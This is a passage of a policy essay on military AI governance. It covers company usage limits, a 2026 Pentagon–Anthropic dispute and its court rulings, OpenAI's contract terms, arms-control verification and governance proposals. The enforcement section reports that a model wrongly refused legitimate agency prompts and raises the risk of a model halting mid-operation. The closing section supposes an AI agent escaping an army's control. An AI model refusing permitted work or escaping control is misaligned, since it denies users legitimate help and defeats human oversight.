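Evidence that AI has already reduced civilian harm is thin, however. No known public study compares civilian deaths per strike with and without it. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says the software has improved a good deal since then, but the Pentagon hasn't published new accuracy figures.

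In Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, more than 130 organisations argue that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm, and they want states to stop using AI in targeting altogether. They are right that human approval proves very little by itself, but their position goes further than the evidence. The Israeli experiments suggest that more informative software changes how people judge a recommendation, and the cadets adjusted their trust to how well the adviser had been tested.

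Shereshevsky warns that finding targets faster could make a war far more destructive, even if every target were correct and every strike passed a lawyer's review. Humanitarian law permits an army to attack lawful targets but doesn't require it to attack all of them, and armies have often held back simply because they couldn't find more. In his example, a human staff identifies 100 lawful targets in a year, while a system produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

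He and the lawyer Yuval Shany suggest setting stricter limits on civilian harm when software has helped choose the target, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would be hard to write, and a defender might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. It is also uncertain how much difference the software makes when two sides hate each other enough to destroy whatever they can find. Nobody yet has the data to tell, but Israel and the United States might have bombed nearly as much with slower tools.

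## Can AI companies' own limits on military use fill the gap?

AI companies' own limits can fill only a small part of the gap, because companies can rarely see how an army uses their models, and governments can press them to drop the limits. But these limits can be binding, unlike a declaration. Armies now buy the kind of general-purpose models that governments met at Bletchley to discuss, and they usually have to accept a usage policy, which lists things customers may not do with a model. A government that breaks a contract may lose the product, and the company can sue, whereas breaking a declaration draws complaints.

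### What the companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, made voluntary safety commitments. More have joined since, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess the severe risks of their frontier models and to set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

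The companies made no promise about military customers. A company that sells a model to an army has the same duties as one that sells it to a bank. Each company also chooses its own thresholds.

One commitment that could still help is the companies' agreement to report publicly on their models' limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". A developer whose tests show that a model cannot reliably choose targets could list targeting as an inappropriate use, but it would not have to refuse a customer who wanted to use the model for targeting anyway. The companies also agreed to share more safety information with their home governments than with the public, treating those governments as trusted partners without considering that a government might itself be the risky user.

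### How the policies changed

Google set its limits first, in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven. Its published principles ruled out weapons and other technologies meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google removed those limits in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments should build AI that "supports national security".

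OpenAI explicitly prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. It then kept only a narrower rule against using its tools to harm people or to "develop or use weapons". By the end of that year it was working with Anduril on defences against drones.

Meta's licence for its Llama models also prohibited "military" and "warfare" uses. In November 2024 the company made an exception for American agencies and their contractors, and for some close allies. Anthropic made its first exceptions in June 2024, allowing selected government agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis. At that point it kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. xAI never had a well-known ban on military use. It launched a government version of its Grok model in July 2025, when the Pentagon gave xAI, Google and Anthropic agreements worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI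 had received one the month before.

There were good reasons to drop the broadest bans, which, read literally, prohibited an army from translating a manual or predicting when a gearbox would fail. But the changes also show how weak a usage policy is as a safeguard. A company can change its policy by editing a web page, without the notice a state normally has to give when it leaves a treaty.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

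The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. By January 2026, Anthropic allowed the Pentagon and its contractors to use its model, Claude, for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, despite both bans.

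The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth's January strategy then extended to every supplier. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. His main worry about surveillance was that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements and browsing, then use a model to combine them into a profile of every resident.

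On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without its restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats are inconsistent, because the military would not need to secure access to Claude if it were too dangerous to use.

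Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated ones.

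The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers thought the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Anthropic still estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the possible loss was roughly ten or more times the agreement's value.

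On 4 March, a day after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about a new contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions in different courts. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended most of the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. The 2010 law in her case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one.

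The government also changed its argument while Lin was considering the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it had no access to models running on military systems. The government's lawyers then argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged update. Lin found this hard to believe because the government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

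The second case, under a broader 2018 law, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during a war. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

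*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with "noble intentions". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot use the old versions for ever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deception and did not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

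The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, since the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, but do not let Hegseth bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic or let other agencies carry out Trump's ban.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)), though three cases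 are limited evidence.

The Pentagon has not waited for a court ruling to move away from Anthropic. Michael said in September that 90% of its classified AI work had already been moved off the company's products (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using them. A victory in court would clear Anthropic's name but would not make the Pentagon use Claude again, because nobody disputes that it may choose its suppliers.

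### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. It said it shared the two red lines and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additions in early March after heavy criticism.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
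|---|---|---|
| General permission | Wide military use, apart from the two bans | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance and, by Altman's account, no use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies |
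| Where the model runs | Government and contractors' systems | Only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones |
| What the company can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Results of the classifiers it runs |

The clause on autonomous weapons is much weaker than OpenAI's red line. If the Pentagon wanted a model to choose targets for a drone swarm, Anthropic's terms would forbid it. OpenAI's would forbid it only if some law or policy required human control, and Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review. The clause may therefore prohibit only what the Pentagon had already prohibited for itself.

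The contract also requires rigorous testing and cites the January 2023 version of the directive, so OpenAI could argue that the testing standard still applies after the rewrite Trump has ordered. The clause on human control refers to department policy without a date, so loosening that policy would probably loosen the contract too.

The additions on surveillance have a similar weakness, because an agency that collects Americans' messages while watching foreigners can say the collection was unintentional. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's changing explanations made it less clear how far the company would go along with the government.

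Much less is public about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Both supply GenAI.mil, so their terms presumably include the "any lawful use" clause. Without the full texts, outsiders can't tell whether either company negotiated anything like OpenAI's technical conditions.

The Decoder reported that everyone was asking why the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. The wording of the limits suggests one reason, since OpenAI's contractual limits mostly follow the law and the Pentagon's own policy, while Anthropic's would have applied even where both allowed the use. Personal hostility probably mattered too, since Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal".

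### Should a supplier have a say?

An elected government has the better claim to decide what its forces may lawfully do, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Arms makers don't normally choose which operations their products are used in. Jerry McGinn of CSIS gave a practical reason for this in NPR's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), saying the Pentagon would otherwise have to negotiate "use cases for every contract".

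Exceptions to a company's limits are also a problem. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request one. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but an emergency exception that depends on a call would give it such a role. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the contract and keeps control over lawful uses.

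Anthropic's best defense of its limits is that it knows how its models fail. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise. Similarly, a helicopter manufacturer can set a maximum load without vetoing anyone's missions. A developer's warning that a model is unfit for a use also helps an army follow the Political Declaration's advice on defined uses and testing.

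This argument supports a warning better than a permanent ban. The Pentagon might test a model inside a particular weapon and find it reliable enough. Anthropic more or less concedes this when it says that AI is not yet reliable enough. The argument is also weaker support for the ban on surveillance. Anthropic did worry that Claude would collect more than its users intended, but a model that could monitor everyone without error would be more alarming. The objection to surveillance is about what the law should permit, and legislators are better placed than a company to settle that.

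Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the two bans would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who would interpret them. For example, if a drone follows a target its pilot has picked, a cautious company might call that autonomous warfare while the army might call it ordinary guidance.

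The fairest outcome would have been for the two sides to part ways, as Amodei had offered. The blacklisting is much harder to defend than the demand, and it affects more than one company. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Suppliers that have watched Anthropic's year in court have good reason not to write their doubts about a model's reliability into their contracts.

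### Enforcing a limit on a secret network

Anthropic could not have enforced its two bans by technical means. On ordinary commercial accounts, it can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the military version, only recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, and it could not change the model or shut it down. If an army had broken the terms, the company would have learned of it only from a leak or a newspaper.

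Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab. He said such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, which covered weapons that act on their own but not software that helps people choose targets.

OpenAI's arrangement should let it see more. It runs and can update classifiers, smaller programs that check users' requests and the model's answers. A classifier could probably detect a request to rank 200 vehicles by military value. But it could not show whether an officer will study the ranking or another program will send the first entry straight to a launcher, because that happens after the model has answered. To find out, OpenAI would need the Pentagon to let it inspect the rest of the system.

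Keeping the model in the cloud is a stronger barrier. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a distant data centre, so the model can't guide its final attack. The model could still direct drones from a headquarters while the link works.

A company can also train a model to refuse some tasks before handing it over. This works even if the company can't see the network the model runs on, but the model may refuse the wrong things. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude and found that it rejected some legitimate prompts, a problem Anthropic helped to fix. The same fault in a headquarters under attack could lead to deaths. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down mid-operation.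 The Pentagon tests each new version before use, which should catch many such refusals, though probably not the rare ones.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these methods works well on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numerical values that make it run. An army can copy it to a classified network, remove its refusals with further training and put it on a drone. The developer can't monitor the copy or withdraw it. A licence may forbid military use, but the developer has little chance of enforcing it against a foreign army.

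In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied, correctly, that its policy prohibited this, but the policy had not prevented it. A few days later, Meta announced an exception for American defence users, who were among the customers most likely to have obeyed the ban.

OpenAI's limits have a similar loophole. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models under a standard licence that does not restrict military use, and the smaller one can run on a good laptop. OpenAI will not put the models it supplies under contract on devices that an army might use for autonomous killing, but an army can download an open-weight model and install it on those devices itself. The army would get a weaker model and no help from the company. That might be enough for finding mentions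 of vehicles in text reports but nowhere near enough for planning a campaign.

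## Why does the gap persist, and what could narrow it?

Companies' self-imposed limits do little to close the gap between the declarations and military practice, so closing it is mostly up to governments, which have reasons to leave it open. The three kinds of gap have different explanations. Rivalry best explains why states stay out of the military declarations, and the split between civilian and defence ministries helps explain why the AI safety summits left out military AI. Vague wording and secrecy best explain why outsiders can rarely prove that a state has broken a promise.

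### Why both sides build

In a security dilemma, when one state takes steps to make itself safer, its rivals feel less safe and do the same. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to build drones that choose their own targets. The table scores each outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

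Whatever B does, A gets more by building: 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

A promise doesn't change these scores, but inspection could. Suppose that if A builds in secret, inspectors have a probability *p* of finding out early enough for B to build too, which cuts A's score from 4 to 2. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, on average, while holding back is worth 3. A does better by keeping its word if *p* is above one half. The numbers are invented, but they show why promises alone achieve so little between rivals. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes the same problem in arms control generally, where no outside body can enforce an agreement and a state may cheat to gain an edge.

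The war in Ukraine fits this model well. Each side jams the other's drones, so whichever side stopped adding autonomy would lose more drones. But the model explains much less about the measures that make up most of the declarations, such as testing and training. Testing a drone and training its pilot take time and money, but they also make the drone more useful, so a state loses little by doing both even if its rival does neither.

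The scores may also be wrong. If drones that pick their own targets could start a war by accident, being the only state to build them might be worth less than 3. Each state would then hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and reassurance would matter more than detecting violations.

### Checking software

Nuclear inspectors could count and measure physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two of Moscow's missiles that looked the same from outside, although a treaty on intermediate-range weapons banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

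An inspector looking at a drone has nothing comparable, because its autonomy may depend on software that its owner can replace after the inspector leaves. Reading the software might not reveal how autonomous the drone is either. Researchers are trying to understand how neural networks behave by examining their internals, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods cannot yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

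This difficulty hasn't always prevented agreements. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, yet nearly every state has joined it. The Soviet Union also joined, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, as sceptics of unverified treaties would have predicted.

Governments have also made checking harder than it needs to be. According to Human Rights Watch, the Geneva expert group's September 2026 text lost its references to explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Traceability lets investigators reconstruct what a system did in a strike. A government that mainly feared cheating by others would have wanted to keep it, even though it wouldn't reassure a rival before a strike.

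### Vague words, separate ministries and "responsible speed"

Vague wording lets governments that disagree endorse the same text. In the Geneva talks, most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan think humanitarian law already implies such a requirement, while the United States sees it only as useful guidance on how to comply with the law.

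The Political Declaration became shorter before it gained support. The version that the United States presented in February 2023 had twelve sets of practices, and the United States had not announced any endorsers by late October, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). The November version had ten and dropped the clause on human control of nuclear weapons. About 30 governments soon endorsed it, though some of them might have accepted the longer text too. A government can endorse a vague declaration without changing what its army does, but the vagueness doesn't explain why the army wants the weapons.

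The division of labour between ministries is another possible cause. Foreign and technology ministries negotiate most declarations, while defence ministries buy the weapons, so a government could contradict its own promises without meaning to deceive anyone. This explanation fits the AI safety summits but fits the military declarations poorly. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers both signed the foreword to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an expert commission that the Netherlands set up at the first REAIM summit. Defence ministries from Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain also commented on drafts.

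Some officials would deny that states' promises contradict what they are building. At the first REAIM summit, Bonnie Jenkins, then a senior American arms control official, described her government's approach as "responsible speed". On this view, testing and training help an army adopt AI, because commanders won't rely on software they distrust. But a Stop Killer Robots official called the American declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

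Jenkins's view is right about the military declarations, none of which limits how fast an army may adopt AI. It is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's latest budget request, which would sharply increase drone spending while making deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office.

### Do non-binding promises change what armies do?

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that high rates of compliance with international agreements can be misleading. Governments tend to sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway, so the agreements may have no effect on their behaviour.

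Military AI seems to fit this pattern. The American directive came before the Political Declaration, and Britain adopted its ethical principles in 2022, before any REAIM texts existed. When a new American administration put speed first in January 2026, the declaration did not visibly slow it. No known study compares states that endorsed the declarations with similar states that didn't, so the best evidence comes from other weapons.

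Non-binding promises have sometimes led states to give up large numbers of weapons. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections, and the two sides withdrew thousands of them from service. American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its commitments. But both leaders had come to see many of these weapons as a danger to their own countries, whereas most governments now see military AI as a capability they lack.

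The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions are binding, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty may also have influenced states that never joined. Between 1991 and 2024 the United States is known to have used only one anti-personnel mine, in Afghanistan in 2002. It had other reasons for restraint, including the danger to its own troops, and it set that restraint aside when Ukraine needed the weapons, sending cluster munitions in 2023 and approving anti-personnel mines in 2024.

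Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the mine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions convention. Al-Monitor (2026) attributes the recent European withdrawals from the mine treaty to Russian threats. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are also missing from Spain's list of countries that endorsed the A Coruña document. Fear of Russia might explain both decisions, which would make the wish not to annoy Washington a less important reason.

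These departures show that a binding treaty can fail when its members feel threatened, but the treaty still makes leaving harder. A state has to give six months' notice and explain its reasons, and it cannot complete its withdrawal from the mine treaty while it is at war. That is probably why Ukraine tried to suspend its obligations instead of withdrawing. A state can abandon a political declaration at any time, without giving notice or reasons.

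### Six proposals

| Proposal | Main supporters | Gap it could narrow |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty outside the CCW | Human Rights Watch and other campaigners | Practice gap, among states that join |
| An incidents agreement and hotlines | GC REAIM | Endorsement gap |
| Published weapons reviews | Human Rights Watch; GC REAIM in part | Practice gap |
| Technical verification | Arms control and AI researchers | Practice gap, for large models |
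| A permanent forum and expert bodies | GC REAIM | Coverage gap |
| Defence at the AI safety summits | A House of Lords committee, for Britain's own policy | Coverage gap |

### A treaty without the major powers

Governments that want binding rules could negotiate among themselves, as they did on mines and cluster munitions, or through the General Assembly, where a majority launched the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended leaving the CCW because major military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block what most members wanted. Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, but thought the alternatives could become more attractive if the expert group failed to agree on a way forward. November's Review Conference did not order treaty negotiations, which has strengthened the case for leaving.

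Many states would be candidates for a treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks. More than 100 had pushed for a new law, according to a *Guardian* report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that a group of African states had joined the call for negotiations in March. If these governments negotiated without Russia and the United States, they could adopt rules that have no chance in Geneva, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty could also turn many of the Geneva draft's recommendations into duties that its members' courts and parliaments could enforce.

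The countries that build most of these weapons would probably stay out of a breakaway treaty, so the endorsement gap would remain where it matters most. Public disapproval might also work less well than it did with mines, because a surgeon can recognise a mine injury, but nobody can tell from a crater whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Al-Monitor reported in March that the chair of the Geneva talks regarded a breakaway treaty as a risk. But waiting for consensus also has a drawback, because autonomous weapons have already reached the battlefield in Ukraine, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out.

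### Hotlines and published reviews

In 1972, after a series of accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft but did not require either navy to give up any ships. GC REAIM credits the agreement with greatly reducing the danger of an unintended clash, and wants states to negotiate a binding equivalent for military AI.

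Suppose an uncrewed American boat loses its radio link and turns towards a Chinese destroyer. Under an incidents agreement, the boat might carry a signal that marks it as uncrewed, and an American officer could call a Chinese one to explain that the turn was a mistake. The two governments would not have to limit any weapon, and neither wants software to start a war, so this is the proposal most likely to attract states that reject the declarations. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for arms control on AI, but they still recommend measures that build confidence through openness and cooperation.

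The main danger with hotlines is that a state could probe its rival's defences on purpose and blame the software. Even an honest officer might not be much help if he doesn't understand what his own system is doing. The other side may also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Publishing weapons reviews would help more with the practice gap. A defence ministry could publish a summary of each review, covering the system's intended uses, its test conditions and any limits lawyers imposed. GC REAIM asks states to publish their testing standards and assess one another's progress, though it doesn't ask them to make every legal review public. It also suggests a database with up to eleven kinds of information on each system, including its known risks, how the developers tested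 it and a description of its code.

Defence ministries will object that if enemies learn a program performs badly in fog, they will attack in fog. Lawyers might also record their doubts less frankly if they expected outsiders to read them. Publishing annual totals instead would avoid most of these problems. If a ministry reported that it had reviewed 40 systems, restricted nine and rejected none, an enemy would learn almost nothing, but members of parliament could ask why none had been rejected.

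### Watching the chips

Inspectors may not be able to see inside a drone's software, but they could watch the data centres where countries train and run the largest models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways to do this:

- security features in the chips that record what they are doing
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
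- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Inspectors would have to confirm that a country used its declared chips as it claimed and had no large hidden stock of others. If two states agreed not to train their largest models on weapons data, for example, inspectors could check records of the training runs, ideally without seeing the models themselves. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin fairly soon. Hardware-based methods need much more work before they could withstand a state determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is more optimistic about the meantime, and argues that physical inspections of data centres can often make up for missing technology.

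However, the six methods would miss most weapons, because they are designed for thousands of advanced chips running for months, while a drone can steer itself with one small processor. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. They think only the chips' own security features and the interception devices might reveal smaller uses of a frontier model. An army is unlikely to welcome a foreign device in a classified data centre.

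*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states would probably accept only less costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. That could change if the dangers became more pressing. A verification system built now would have little to check, since none of the declarations restricts the size of military models or the data armies train them on. It would be more useful as preparation for a future agreement.

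### The Global Commission's plan

GC REAIM made five core recommendations, and RSIS found two of them in the A Coruña document. States agreed to base military AI on law and ethical principles, and to adopt national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life. They left out the other three: a binding agreement on human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum on military AI, and a network of experts to advise governments. The endorsers only "take note" of the commission's report in the text from Spain's Foreign Ministry.

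RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals, and that governments are wary of paying for new organisations. The commission reasonably answers that a binding agreement on nuclear weapons would mostly formalise what Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States already say, since by its count all five have committed in some form to keeping decisions to use these weapons in human hands. But other states couldn't inspect compliance, and the recommendation covers the decision to use the weapons without mentioning the computer-generated warnings that might lead to it.

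The proposed forum has become a little more realistic since the UN talks of June 2026 and Kenya's decision to host the next REAIM summit. The commission suggests that yearly REAIM meetings could grow into a permanent body, with working groups on topics like decision support. This would give states somewhere to discuss the military uses of AI that the talks on autonomous weapons leave out, though discussion alone wouldn't produce rules.

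GC REAIM also supports a military counterpart to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which is limited to non-military matters. The new panel could investigate questions that nobody has answered publicly, such as whether AI-assisted strikes kill fewer civilians than other strikes. But armies hold most of the evidence, and without access to it the panel would have to rely on leaks and company marketing material, as everyone else does.

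### Defence at the AI safety summits

Governments could also return to the summits where they first discussed frontier AI together and drop the restriction to civilian uses. They could promise to test for dangerous behaviour in the models their own armies use, as they ask companies to do with theirs. The House of Lords committee made a similar proposal when it urged Britain to apply the Bletchley principles to defence. Of the six proposals, this one would narrow the coverage gap most directly.

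Adding defence to a summit declaration would probably reduce the number of signatories. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi text but not the A Coruña text on military AI. A summit declaration that covered defence could therefore lack the endorsement of the three governments whose forces matter most.

A narrower promise on loss of control might survive, because an AI agent that escaped one army's control could harm both that army and its rivals. Governments could agree to run the same tests on military agents as on commercial ones, and to tell each other only that they had done so. The promise would be almost impossible to verify, but no army would have to give up a weapon or reveal a secret. It would still need support from the US administration, which is hostile to global governance of AI.
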